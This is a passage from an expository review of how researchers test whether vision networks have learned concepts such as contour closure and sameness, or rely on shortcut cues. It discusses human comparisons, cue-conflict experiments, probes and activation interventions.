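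Adding the test style to the training images sometimes lowered accuracy. When the other styles were already present, adding sketches of some answer categories reduced accuracy on sketches of the remaining categories from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a shortcut, assigning any sketch to one of the categories it had seen as sketches. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of categories that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%, which suggests that the network had been using the style itself as a cue. A network trained on contours could use line width in the same way if, for example, the thick lines in its training set were more often closed than open.

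The results on doodles show most clearly that a network can learn a style without connecting it to the others. One network was trained on all the categories in other styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches, but on doodles of only some categories. It recognised 50.7% of new doodles in the categories it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% in the rest. Kempf and colleagues also found that doodles shared fewer intermediate features and active units with the other styles. This is consistent with a network having learned separate solutions for different styles, each of which works well as long as the test stays within what the network saw in training.

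Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on category labels instead of captions. Greater variety helped these too, but CLIP did better, which they attribute to the richer information in captions. They cite Fang and colleagues (2022), who found that captions mattered little compared with the choice of training images. These findings make the variety of CLIP's images a likely cause of the same-different results, though not necessarily the only one.

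### Separating a learned concept from a familiar variant

Training on a wider range of images can raise a network's score on a variant either by leading it to a rule that holds for any drawing style or by making the variant part of the training distribution, where a cue is enough. Familiarity with the variant raises both probabilities in the likelihood ratio, because it makes a pass more likely for networks that use the concept and for networks that use a cue. If the closed-contour network were trained on lines 1 to 10 pixels wide and then passed a test with 5-pixel lines, the pass would be no better evidence than the original score of 99.95%.

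Holding back one value from the middle of a range is of little use, so it is better to hold back a whole property, for instance by training on many line widths and colours and then testing on binarised lines. The leave-one-out tests of Puebla and Bowers and of Gupta and colleagues follow this principle, but the filled, coloured and wider polygons are just the irregular polygons redrawn, so when one of these sets is left out, its shapes remain in the training images.

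A more effective approach is to familiarise the network with the style through a task whose labels carry no information about the concept. Puebla and Bowers did this by training networks to judge relative position on all ten sets but same-different on only one. For closed contours, a network could be trained to judge whether the main contour lies in the left or right half of the image using lines of every width and colour, but to judge closure using only thin black lines. If it then judged closure correctly in thick white lines, it could not have learned to do so from labelled examples of closure in that style.

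CLIP's pre-training images almost certainly included line drawings, letters and coloured shapes, so the test sets used by Tartaglini and colleagues were new only relative to the fine-tuning images. But few captions would have stated whether two objects were identical, so pre-training probably exposed the network to many drawing styles while giving it little direct training in judging whether objects were the same. The transfer from squiggles to the other sets is therefore still reasonably strong evidence that the network applied one comparison to all of them.

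Even if a network was trained on the new style in another task, a cue based on line ends could carry over to that style just as a sound rule would, so the test images must still break the suspected cue. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, separating an object from its background. For most of the pre-trained transformers, simple classifiers on their features still worked when the researchers replaced the textures at random and used randomly generated shapes, so neither a consistent texture nor a familiar outline could explain the result. For closure, the equivalent is a variant with open contours as flankers, drawn in the withheld style.

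Some controls do not show whether a network has learned a concept or a cue. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a network that scored 84.43% on a pattern-completion task and 23.81% on a version in which the correct answer was chosen at random. The paper presents the low score as confirmation that the network captures the relation instead of exploiting shortcuts. But random answers remove every regularity, so a network that relied on a cue would also have failed. The control could detect little beyond an accidental leak of the label into the images.

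Adding more training images is more informative, because a network with a general rule should keep working as the images move further from the training examples, whereas one that relies on local cues needs new examples for each new range. In *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, performance at judging complete squares still collapsed with more training data, but at larger image sizes. A larger vision transformer did not reliably delay the collapse further. The paper concludes that greater capacity had not led the networks to learn the concept. That is a reasonable reading, although a sound rule could also become harder to learn as the images grow.

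## Broken contours shown to people and to networks

Funke and colleagues assumed that people would do well with dashed contours but did not test this. Other researchers have tested people and networks on the same broken outlines. The tasks were to name an object or find a contour, not to judge whether a contour was closed, but the results show how well each performs when a line has gaps.

### Naming objects from fragments

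In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on pictures of 48 everyday objects, four in each of 12 categories such as boots, lamps and binoculars. A program extracted each object's contours from a photograph and replaced them with separate elements, either short line segments that followed the contour's direction or dots, which have no direction. The densest images contained as many elements as would fit without overlapping, and the sparsest had 12% of that number, with seven levels in between.

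Half the participants saw segments and half saw dots. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise, and the participant then chose one of the 12 categories. Random guessing would be correct 8.3% of the time.

The researchers tested the networks in two ways. For 621 of them, they mapped the network's existing ImageNet labels to the 12 categories, with no further training. For all 1,038, they also froze the network and trained a new linear classifier on its features, using 120 other fragmented images at each level. The second test is a legibility check, like the one suggested for closed contours.

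People were nearly perfect on the photographs and on unbroken contours, and so were most networks. For the fragmented images, the researchers summarised accuracy with curves of the form

accuracy = a ln(x) + b,

where *x* is the number of elements as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives approximate values calculated from these curves, with segments and dots combined.

| Elements shown | People | Networks with a new classifier | Networks without further training |
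|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

Doubling the number of elements raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points in people, but by only 6 in networks with a new classifier and 3 in those without one. Lonnqvist and colleagues write that even with a new classifier, networks were barely above chance when shown 35% of the elements. But their curve shows about 35% accuracy at that level, four times chance, so the features had evidently kept some of the information.

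Even with the maximum number of elements, people got about one image in six wrong at this display time. These images differ from dashed circles, and naming a boot is a different task from judging closure, but people are clearly less accurate when an outline is broken. Anyone who uses dashed contours as a variant should therefore measure human accuracy instead of assuming it.

Participants saw the same 48 objects at every level, from the sparsest to the densest, so the order of the images might have helped them. To check, the researchers showed ten new people only the densest fragments, along with the contours and photographs, and found no difference. With only five people for each kind of element, the check could have missed a modest benefit.

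### Which networks came closest

Training set size predicted accuracy best. Its correlation with the scores from the new classifiers was 0.81, compared with 0.33 for computation per image. The type of network mattered less than either. Only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that answers in words when asked about an image, came close to human accuracy without further training.

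It is hard to tell what these networks learned from the larger collections. The collections probably contain more partly hidden objects, from which a network could learn to join visible pieces. But they probably also contain more drawings, logos and dotted patterns, which would make the test images more familiar. Lonnqvist and colleagues did not publish their images until after the tests, though they acknowledge that some networks may have trained on similar ones.

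People did better with segments than with dots, by almost two standard deviations. The advantage was about 1.5 standard deviations for networks with a new classifier and about 0.8 for the other networks. The researchers call this difference in accuracy the *integration bias* and treat it as a sign of contour integration, because a segment shows where the contour goes next. Networks trained on more images had a larger bias (a correlation of 0.59), and those with a larger bias did better overall.

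That last correlation is weaker evidence for contour integration than it looks. Let *S* be a network's accuracy on segments and *D* its accuracy on dots. If overall accuracy is the average of the two, then across networks

Cov(S − D, (S + D)/2) = ½[Var(S) − Var(D)].

The correlation is therefore positive whenever networks differ more on segments than on dots, whatever the reason. For example, a network near chance on both cannot have a large bias. A segment also shows the local direction of the outline, which might help a network recognise part of an object without joining the segments. Shifting each segment slightly sideways would help to show whether networks join the segments or only use their directions, because the segments would keep their directions but no longer line up.

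Lonnqvist and colleagues trained ResNet-18s, smaller relatives of the ResNet-50, on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of its images. These networks did better on fragmented objects, acquired an integration bias, and relied more on shape and less on texture, but became slightly worse at recognising ordinary photographs. Adding unbroken contours to the training images had almost no effect on the integration bias or the shape bias. Experience with solid outlines did not prepare a network for broken ones, and the closed-contour network saw only solid lines in fine-tuning.

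### Detecting a contour among separate elements

In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez fine-tuned networks on broken contours and obtained much higher scores. Each image contained 256 Gabor elements, which are small blurred patches of stripes. In half of the images, 12 of these lined up along a path. In the other half, the elements stood in the same places but the 12 pointed in random directions, so the networks could not use position to tell the two kinds of image apart.

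The best linear classifier on any layer of a frozen AlexNet, pre-trained on ImageNet, reached only 68%. A frozen ResNet-50 reached about 69% and a frozen vision transformer 58%, so self-attention did not help. Fine-tuning AlexNet on the task raised its best score to 94.3%.

A network might also take a shortcut by looking for nearby elements with similar directions, whether or not they formed a continuous path. To test for this, the researchers shifted the elements up to 8 pixels sideways from the path, which left their directions unchanged and their neighbours close by. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew and was near chance at 8 pixels, half the width of an element. This is good evidence that the network used alignment.

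People then saw two images in succession, one with a contour and one without, and chose the one with the contour. The contours varied in curvature, with angles of 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees between successive elements. The 78 people in the main analysis detected the straighter contours well and did worse as curvature increased.

For the networks, the researchers compared the outputs for the two images in each pair, so the result does not depend on a decision threshold. They then correlated the size of the difference with the percentage of people who got that pair right.

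| Curvature of the paths in fine-tuning | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| A broad range | 0.19 |
| 20 degrees only | 0.77 |
| 45 degrees only | 0.20 |
| 60 degrees only | −0.49 |
| 75 degrees only | −0.63 |

The accuracy of the network trained on a broad range of curvatures barely fell on sharp curves, and it detected the sharpest ones better than people did. The network fine-tuned only on 20-degree curves became less accurate as curves sharpened, as people did. The negative correlations suggest that networks trained on sharp curves were least accurate on the paths that people found easiest.

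Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez describe the correlation of 0.77 as close to the most that noise in the human data would allow. They take the limit to be 0.786, the estimated reliability of the human scores, which is the correlation expected between two groups of people whose scores are both noisy. A network's outputs contain no such noise, so a perfect predictor could reach the square root of the reliability, about 0.89. The 20-degree network was also the best of 16 networks, each trained on a different single curvature. The match is still close, but there is more room for improvement than the comparison with 0.786 suggests.

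The results of the two studies are compatible. Lonnqvist and colleagues mostly tested networks on an unfamiliar style, adding at most a classifier on top of frozen features, while Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez trained all the weights on that style. Where their procedures overlapped, both studies found that frozen features supported only modest accuracy and that training on fragments improved it. So feedforward networks can learn to use broken contours, but ordinary training on photographs usually does not teach them to do it well.

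Feedback connections may still make the task easier. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025) proposes a network with such connections and reports better perception of abutting gratings, figures in which a border seems to run between two offset sets of stripes although no line marks it.

### Different measures of closure

Studies of the Gestalt principle of *closure*, the tendency to see fragments as one complete figure, have reached opposite conclusions about networks, partly because they measured different things. Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured classification accuracy. They froze nine pre-trained networks, gave each a new output layer, and trained only that layer on 320 images of complete polygons with 3 to 12 sides. Then they removed 10% to 90% of each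 side, always from the middle, so the corners remained.

Accuracy fell sharply with only 10% of each side missing, but stayed well above chance until 20% to 30% was gone, and then dropped quickly. Zhang and colleagues required stable accuracy as evidence of closure and concluded that the networks did not show it.

This criterion is demanding, and the people in Lonnqvist and colleagues' experiment would not have met it either, because they also did worse as elements disappeared. The networks in the polygon study had not fully learned the original task. On the complete polygons, which were also the training images, the lowest accuracy was between 40% and 50% and the highest was about 90%. The output layers had been trained only on features of complete polygons, so they may have misclassified broken ones even when the features contained usable information. That study tested no people, who might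 also struggle to tell eleven sides from twelve.

An earlier experiment, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found closure in Inception, a convolutional network, and in a simpler one. It compared the networks' representations of complete triangles, fragments aligned as a triangle, and disordered fragments. The representation of the complete triangle was closer to that of the aligned fragments than to that of the disordered ones. Suppose, for illustration, that similarity to the complete triangle is 0.7 for aligned fragments and 0.5 for disordered ones. The network shows closure by this measure, but an output layer that outputs "triangle" only when the similarity is at least 0.9 will reject both.

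A third approach is to have a network draw the missing piece. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images. These networks continued a contour across a hidden gap even when the researchers added as many as 12 gaps elsewhere in the outline, so continuing a line did not require an otherwise closed figure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulation does not isolate a preference for closure, because each new gap also removes part of the contour.

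None of these measures tests the rule from the closed-contour task. A network can represent a dashed triangle much like a solid one, or fill in its gaps, and still correctly classify the line as broken. A person might do the same if asked whether an ant could walk along the line without leaving it.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers comparing people with machines should routinely ask whether a failure reflects a lack of competence or only a constraint on performance, as developmental psychologists do when comparing infants with adults. He describes three ways to make human–machine comparisons fairer.

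The first approach is to give machines human limitations. People often notice nothing odd about adversarial examples, possibly because their eyes never register the tiny changes. When researchers altered images to fool networks that saw them through a simulated retina, the images also fooled people who saw them briefly.

The second is to give people the limitations of machines. Some networks label certain patterns of noise as a "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd given that they must choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same kind of list agreed with the networks more often than chance.

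The third precaution is to adapt the task to each system. People recognise small pieces of a photograph well, but their accuracy collapses once the pieces shrink past a critical size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually when they were tested on pieces chosen for people. When Funke and colleagues instead used pieces selected by the networks, they found the same sudden collapse.

Input resolution can by itself determine whether a network passes a test. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez also had networks judge the small offset between two lines surrounded by other shapes. AlexNet could not learn this task even when trained directly on such images. The researchers suggest that its large first-layer filters, applied at widely spaced positions, miss the fine detail. VGG19, which has smaller filters and samples the image more densely, learned the task with fine-tuning. AlexNet's failure is therefore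 weak evidence about its ability to group shapes.

For closed contours, there are controls for the most plausible excuses:

| Possible excuse | Control |
|---|---|
| The early layers lose the lines | Test whether their output still shows something else about the drawing, such as which half contains the main contour |
| The output is badly calibrated | Choose a new threshold, or compare the outputs for the open and closed image of each pair |
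| The drawing style is unfamiliar | Train the network on that style in a task unrelated to closure |
| People had an easier test | Measure people on every variant, with equal display times and no feedback |

Fair comparisons can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but the reason might be their vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, his failure was better evidence that he lacked the ability to learn language than a failure to speak would have been.

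Firestone regarded the same-different task as the equivalent case for machines. Networks had failed it in simple images with only two possible answers, so neither the input nor the choice of labels seemed to blame, though he allowed that another test might yet reveal the ability. Gupta and colleagues later weakened the case by getting small convolutional networks of the same general kind to learn the task, changing only how the networks were trained. A failure can therefore be due to training even when input and output have been ruled out as causes.

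The opposite mistake is to excuse every failure. If a network fails on thick lines, one can attribute the failure to its filters, or, if it has already trained on thick lines in another task, to too little training. No result would then count against the claim that the network has the concept. Each excuse lowers P(pass | concept), but the network has still failed the test.

An excuse for a network's failure deserves weight if it makes a prediction that could turn out false. If the early layers cannot handle thick lines, the network should also be unable to tell whether a thick contour is on the left or the right. If it can, the excuse is much less convincing. Puebla and Bowers's networks, for example, judged the relative position of two objects almost perfectly but could not tell whether the objects were the same. Position needs less detail than sameness, so such a check can weaken an excuse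 but not rule it out. Researchers should ideally choose the check before they see the results on the variants, so that they cannot keep trying checks until one supports the network.

Human scores need as much scrutiny as the network's. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term *anthropofabulation* for the bias of scoring other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that accurate claims about algorithms depend on rigorous comparisons with people. Assuming that people would score nearly 100% on dashed contours could be an example of anthropofabulation. Measuring their scores might show that the gap between people and the network is smaller than it seemed.

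### A lifetime of dashed lines

People have years of practice with dashed lines, from road markings, stitching and coupon borders. The closed-contour network was fine-tuned only on solid lines, and its pre-training on photographs did not require it to treat a row of dashes as one line.

Li and colleagues found experimental evidence that such differences in experience matter. They continued training two copies of one masked autoencoder, the first on 100,000 natural images and the second on texforms, which are distorted versions of those images that keep some texture and coarse form but break up the objects. Both copies then completed the same Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs suggest the corners of a larger shape. The researchers scored the completed edges from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the intended outline. The copy trained on natural images averaged 0.52, and the copy trained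 on texforms averaged 0.26.

The copies had the same design and starting weights and received the same test images, so the difference came from the further training. The reported spread measures variation across figures, not across repeated training runs. The experiment also changed an ability that the network already had, so it does not show how such an ability first develops.

How much to allow for differences in experience depends on the question. To find out whether feedforward networks are less suited than brains to perceiving closure, researchers have to match the experience of the two as far as possible. They don't need to do this to find out whether one frozen network has a rule that works in any drawing style, because a lack of experience may explain why the network has no such rule but doesn't change the result.

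People and networks cannot be fully matched in experience, since no adult can unlearn dashed lines. Researchers could come closer by inventing a style that is new to people too, such as contours made of tiny unfamiliar symbols. They would show people and networks the same examples of closed and open contours in ordinary lines, then test both on the new style without feedback. People would still have a lifetime of experience adapting to new kinds of drawing, but they would have had no practice with the one in the test.

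## Experiments that identify which cue a network uses

If a network fails on a variant of the test images, that is evidence that its answers depend on something besides the concept, but many cues could cause the same failure. To find the cue, researchers have trained networks that can use only local information, shown networks images in which two cues indicate different answers, and changed a network's activations while it processes an image.

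### A network that sees only small patches

Funke and colleagues trained a second network, BagNet-33, on the closed-contour task. It is a ResNet-50 with most of the 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters, so each unit in its last convolutional layer receives information from an area of at most 33 by 33 pixels. Most of the main contours are much larger than that, so BagNet-33 cannot use the whole line to determine whether it closes. It still classified close to 90% of the images correctly.

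BagNet's design also makes its answers easy to trace. Apart from a constant, its output is the average of separate values for the patches:

z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K)/K.

Here *K* is the number of patches, and a positive value counts towards "open". The researchers coloured each part of an image by its value to produce a *heatmap*. Most patches had values near zero, but open images contained many more patches with clearly positive values. These patches often showed the end of a line at a short edge, with a corner close by.

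That combination reveals the answer because every flanker segment is at least 32 pixels long. A line end with a corner less than 32 pixels away can therefore only belong to an open main contour.

BagNet probably did not use this cue alone. If the cue appears in a share *s* of the open images and never in the closed ones, a network that detects it perfectly and uses nothing else scores ½ + s/2. For that network to reach 90%, the cue would have to appear in 80% of the open images. But contours with only three or four segments usually have longer edges. BagNet may also have detected two line ends facing each other across a narrow gap, though this is a conjecture.

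To find out whether the ResNet-50 used the same cue as BagNet, the researchers tested both networks on the variant with asymmetric flankers. Its two-segment flankers have one long and one short segment, so line ends at short edges also appear in closed images. BagNet failed on this variant, while the ResNet-50 did well. The researchers chose the best decision threshold for both networks, so a shifted output cannot explain BagNet's failure. The ResNet-50 evidently did not depend heavily on line ends at short edges. Success on this variant is stronger evidence than success on most tests, because the variant disrupts one identified cue without changing the style of the lines.

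A substitute network such as BagNet can show that a task has a shortcut, but not that another network uses it. BagNet's result means that a score of 90% on this task is no evidence of contour integration. To reach 99.95%, the ResNet-50 must have used information that BagNet lacked or failed to use in about one image in ten, but that information could have been closure or a cue spread over a larger area. BagNet also trained for ten times as many epochs, with new images in each, so the two networks might have learned different cues even if they had processed equally large patches.

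A closer comparison would use individual images. If the ResNet-50 relied on the short-edge cue, it should give a stronger "open" output for open contours with the cue than for those without it.

*Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks* trains a standard convolutional network alongside a BagNet, with an objective intended to separate local from global processing. It uses the BagNet to help steer training away from local cues, rather than to diagnose reliance on them afterwards.

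### Local edges in conflict with overall shape

A network may not need a cue and still follow it whenever it is present. Researchers can find out which of two cues decides the answer by putting them in conflict. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, did this with silhouettes that a network already recognised. The network's performance hardly changed when they rearranged the parts of an object, which destroyed its overall shape but kept many of its local edges. Performance fell sharply when they gave the object a serrated edge, which altered the local edges but kept the overall shape. People had much more trouble with the rearranged silhouettes than with the serrated ones.

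The serrated edges alone would be weak evidence, since they might simply have prevented the network's early filters from extracting usable features. The rearranged silhouettes make that explanation less important, because the network still classified objects correctly after their overall shape was destroyed.

In *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020), Baker, Lu and colleagues used an even simpler task. They fine-tuned AlexNet, pre-trained on ImageNet, to distinguish outlines of circles from outlines of squares, and it misclassified only about 1% of new outlines. They then tested it on four circles made of small corners and four squares made of small half-circles, so that the local edges conflicted with the overall shape.

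AlexNet's label matched the overall shape in only two of the eight images, both small circles. It labelled all four squares "circle" and the two large circles "square". VGG-19's labels were the same. The researchers also removed the corners from ordinary squares, and AlexNet's output was still "square" with high confidence, so straight edges were part of the cue.

A preference for one answer can look like a preference for one cue. A network that always answered "circle" would match the overall shape in four of these eight images and the local edges in the other four. In practice, a ResNet-50 trained to rely less on texture called almost every shape tested a circle, giving "square" a higher probability than "circle" only for true squares, a rectangle and a right triangle. AlexNet's two "square" answers for large circles are therefore the most informative, because a general preference for "circle"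 cannot explain them.

The researchers next made local edges useless as a cue. They trained AlexNet on circles and squares drawn with straight lines, squiggles, cloud-like bumps or stars, so that each kind of edge appeared equally often in both shapes. AlexNet learned the task almost perfectly, and its answers matched the overall shape in six of the eight conflict images. VGG-19 improved from two to four. Retraining only AlexNet's last layer worked about as well as retraining all its weights, so the necessary features were already present after ImageNet pre-training.

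A conflict test can only distinguish between the cues that the researchers thought to put in conflict. Instead of overall shape, the retrained AlexNet might have used a third feature that separated the new training images and happened to agree with overall shape in most of the conflict images. Baker and colleagues tested the retrained network on 2,378 new images with straight elements placed around a circle or a square, along with other new probes. They concluded that it was still not sensitive to how the local elements were arranged.

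### Colour, texture and shape

In the same-different task, two objects can match in some properties and differ in others. Tartaglini and colleagues used this to find out which properties vision transformers compared. In their coloured-shape training images, "same" objects matched in colour, texture and shape, while "different" objects differed in all three. A network could require any one property, any two or all three to match, so at least seven rules fit these images.

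Tartaglini and colleagues first removed cues from the images. A greyscale version kept texture but not colour, and a masked version covered every object in plain grey, leaving only shape. A ViT-B/16 trained from random weights on the coloured images scored 92.9% on new coloured images, 66.2% on greyscale ones and 62.6% on masked ones. They conclude that the network had learned to compare only colour.

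The greyscale result is better evidence of a preference for colour than the drop on the masked images. The same design scored only 53.5% on masked images even when trained on them, so without pre-training it could barely learn to compare shapes. Networks trained on greyscale images, however, reached 78.8%, about 13 points more than the network trained on colour, so the design could have learned a comparison that worked better without colour.

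The researchers then tested all eight combinations of matching properties. The table gives the percentage of images each network called "same". The column headings give each network's pre-training and the version of the images used in training.

| Properties the two objects share | None, coloured | CLIP, coloured | CLIP, greyscale | CLIP, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
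| Shape | 15% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Texture | 17% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Texture and shape | 16% | 9% | 6% | 24% |
| Colour | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| Colour and shape | 87% | 41% | 26% | 47% |
| Colour and texture | 96% | 89% | 59% | 2% |
| All three | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shape had almost no effect on the answers of the network without pre-training. Whether or not the other two properties matched, matching the shape changed the share of "same" answers by at most one percentage point, while matching the colour raised it by 71 to 81 points. This is much clearer evidence that the network used colour than the drops in accuracy were.

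After training on coloured shapes, the CLIP transformer was almost perfect on greyscale and masked images, so it could compare shapes. But when two objects had the same colour and texture and different shapes, it still called them "same" 89% of the time. The results on greyscale and masked images alone would have suggested that it did not rely strongly on any one cue.

This description is incomplete, because the network correctly classified almost all pairs of different masked objects as "different", although they also have the same colour and the same blank surface. A match between two plain grey surfaces apparently influenced the network's answer less than a match between two colourful textures. The relative influence of colour, texture and shape therefore depended on the objects and did not follow a fixed ranking.

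After training on masked images, the CLIP transformer classified only 2% of object pairs that matched only in colour and texture as "same". Tartaglini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network compares shape when the training images offer no other cue. Matching shape had become necessary but was not enough, since the network classified just 4% of pairs that matched only in shape as "same". A network that compared shape alone would have classified all of them as "same". The CLIP transformer seems to have required close overall similarity, which is nearer to the researchers' definition of "same" than a pure shape rule.

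Calling objects of different shapes "same" is an error by that definition, but no training image ruled it out. Several rules fit the training images, and the test measures which one the network tends to adopt. To teach the network the intended rule, researchers could add training images in which the objects differ in only one property.

### Number in conflict with proportion

The same method works for quantities. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared an AlexNet pre-trained on ImageNet with an untrained one that had random weights. They trained a linear classifier on each network's responses to decide which of two images contained more dots. With white dots on black, the accuracies were almost equal, at 84.5% for the untrained network and 85.4% for the pre-trained one.

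They then trained classifiers to choose which of two images of black and white dots had the higher proportion of white dots. In conflict pairs, this image contained fewer white dots, such as four out of six compared with six out of twelve. On these pairs, accuracy was 49.9% for the untrained network and 60.6% for the pre-trained one.

Pre-training on photographs thus made a difference that barely showed in the ordinary number test. However, the conflict test was about proportion rather than number, and its pairs were deliberately close in both quantities. The fall from about 85% to 50% or 60% therefore cannot be attributed to conflict alone.

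A classifier that consistently followed the number of white dots would get every conflict pair wrong and score 0%, so a score near 50% does not mean that the classifier followed number. At 49.9%, either the untrained network's responses contained no usable information about such small differences in proportion, or the two cues cancelled out. The score on pairs in which number and proportion agree would help to decide between these explanations, because it should be well above 50% if number influenced the answers.

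### Measuring activations

In all these tests, researchers infer the cue from the network's answers. They can also look for it in the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce for a given image.

Tartaglini and colleagues investigated why their best same-different network called nearly all pairs of rectangles "same". They gave the network 1,000 single objects from each image set and measured how similar its final activations were for different objects. In five of the sets on which it did badly, including rectangles and straight lines, these activations were more similar than in any set on which it did well. This fits their suggestion that the network answers "same" whenever two objects are similar enough. The arrows set does not fit, because the network also did poorly on it even though its activations for different arrows were not unusually similar.

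Activations for two images can be correlated even if the network is not sensitive to overall shape. When Baker and colleagues compared AlexNet's responses to circles and squares, the early layers may have been responding to little more than which parts of the image contained lines. With large shapes, an early layer responded most similarly to an ordinary circle and a circle made of corners, which is consistent with sensitivity to overall shape. But when the ordinary circle and square were small and off-centre, the responses were most similar for pairs of similar size, even though their local edges and overall shapes both differed.

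### Changing activations to test a rule

An intervention gives stronger evidence than a correlation. If a network computes its answer from some internal quantity, changing that quantity should change the answer in a predictable way. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out the logic with a small circuit. It receives four inputs, a₁ to a₄, each 0 or 1, and calculates

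- b₁ = 1 if a₁ and a₂ are equal, otherwise 0
- b₂ = 1 if a₃ and a₄ are equal, otherwise 0
- c = 1 if b₁ and b₂ are equal, otherwise 0.

A neural network could give the right value of *c* for all 16 possible inputs without calculating b₁ or b₂ along the way. An *interchange intervention* can test whether the network calculates them, by copying part of its activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

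If the main input is 0, 0, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not, so b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0 and c = 0. In the other input, 0, 1, 0, 0, the first pair does not match, so b₁ = 0. If certain units represent b₁, copying their activations from the other run into the main run should make both comparisons 0 and change the final answer to c = 1. The circuit predicts this answer even though it is wrong for 0, 0, 0, 1, which is still the network's input.

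In general, the test is whether

translate(result of the changed network) = result of the changed circuit

for every intervention considered, where "translate" turns activations into values of b₁, b₂ and *c*. In the small network that Geiger and colleagues use as an example, two units calculate max(0, a₁ − a₂) and max(0, a₂ − a₁). These are equal only if a₁ = a₂, so the translation for b₁ simply checks whether the two units agree.

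### Interventions on the same-different relation

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) applied this method to vision transformers. Each object in their images had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. In the first task, the network decided whether two objects matched in both shape and colour. In the second, the image contained two pairs of objects, and the correct answer was "same" if both pairs matched or neither did. The second task has the structure of the four-input circuit, with objects in place of zeros and ones. CLIP transformers reached at least 97% accuracy on new images in both tasks.

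The researchers first examined which image patches drew on which others through self-attention. In the first half of the CLIP transformer's 12 layers, patches mostly attended to other patches of the same object. Around layer 5 or 6, attention shifted to the other object in the pair and then, in the task with two pairs, to the other pair. This is the order one would expect if the network encoded each object before comparing them.

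They then searched the activations for a set of directions that carried colour and another that carried shape. Writing *h* for the activations and *P* for the part that lies along the colour directions, the intervention is

h(new) = h(main) − P h(main) + P h(other).

One experiment replaced the network's colour information about an object with that from another image and left everything else unchanged. If two objects differed only in colour, giving one the colour information of the other should change the network's answer from "different" to "same". Replacing the information in the early layers usually had this effect, and the same method worked for shape. The network therefore stored colour and shape separately and used both.

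To test whether the comparison worked only for familiar colours and shapes, the researchers inserted artificial values, giving both objects the same new value to produce "same" or two different new values to produce "different". Sums of two real objects' values worked best, and blends worked less well. Values sampled one dimension at a time had limited success, and random values did not work. The comparison therefore extended beyond a memorised list of pairs, but not to arbitrary values.

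The clearest evidence that the network represents "same" internally came from the task with two pairs. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could classify pairs as matching or not, and gave one direction for "same" and another for "different". When the researchers added the "different" direction to the layer 5 activations for a matching pair, the network reliably responded as if the pair did not match. Adding the direction that already described the pair had little effect. Because the same direction worked for pairs of many shapes and colours, the network must have represented the relation at least partly independently of the objects.

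Behavioural tests cannot provide the evidence that an intervention can, because a network that relies on a cue might give the same answers as one that has learned the concept. A network with no internal record of whether each pair matched would be very unlikely to change its answers correctly when researchers altered the activity thought to encode that record. Success in the intervention therefore has a higher likelihood ratio than another pass on similar images.

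Internal analysis can also distinguish between causes that produce the same behaviour. Lepori and colleagues trained transformers from random weights with two kinds of additional guidance. One encouraged an early layer to store shape and colour separately, and the other encouraged the network to attend within objects first and between objects later. The table gives accuracy on new images.

| Additional guidance | Two objects | Two pairs |
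|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Staged attention | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Both | Not reported | 94.1% |

With two objects, either kind of guidance was enough. With two pairs, the network needed both, and even then it scored only 77.4% on combinations of shape and colour not seen in training. A network that scores 50% may therefore be describing the objects badly, comparing them badly, or both. The experiment shows which changes are enough to fix the failure, but not that their absence was its only cause, because the guidance also gave the network extra information about each object's shape and colour.

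### Where internal evidence can mislead

A network may not use everything that a probe can read. After layer 5, Lepori and colleagues' probe could still tell almost perfectly whether a pair matched, but changing the activations in the same way no longer reliably changed the answer. The probe alone would have made the later layers look just as important as the earlier ones.

A failed intervention is ambiguous too. From about layer 6 onwards, the object patches attended mostly to background patches, which suggests that the network had moved its intermediate results there. The researchers changed the activations of the object patches, so they may have changed a copy that the network no longer used.

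Even if classifiers can accurately read two quantities from a network's activations, the network may not represent them separately. Cho and colleagues altered the activations of 12 pre-trained networks to increase or decrease the similarity between the directions for number and proportion. Classifiers retrained on the altered activations could read both quantities about as well as before. But removing all variation along the directions for one quantity impaired the classifier for the other more when the directions were more similar. By analogy, a probe might read closure perfectly from activations in which closure and line width are entangled. The networks themselves had no output for number or proportion, so Cho and colleagues' results concern classifiers that the researchers added.

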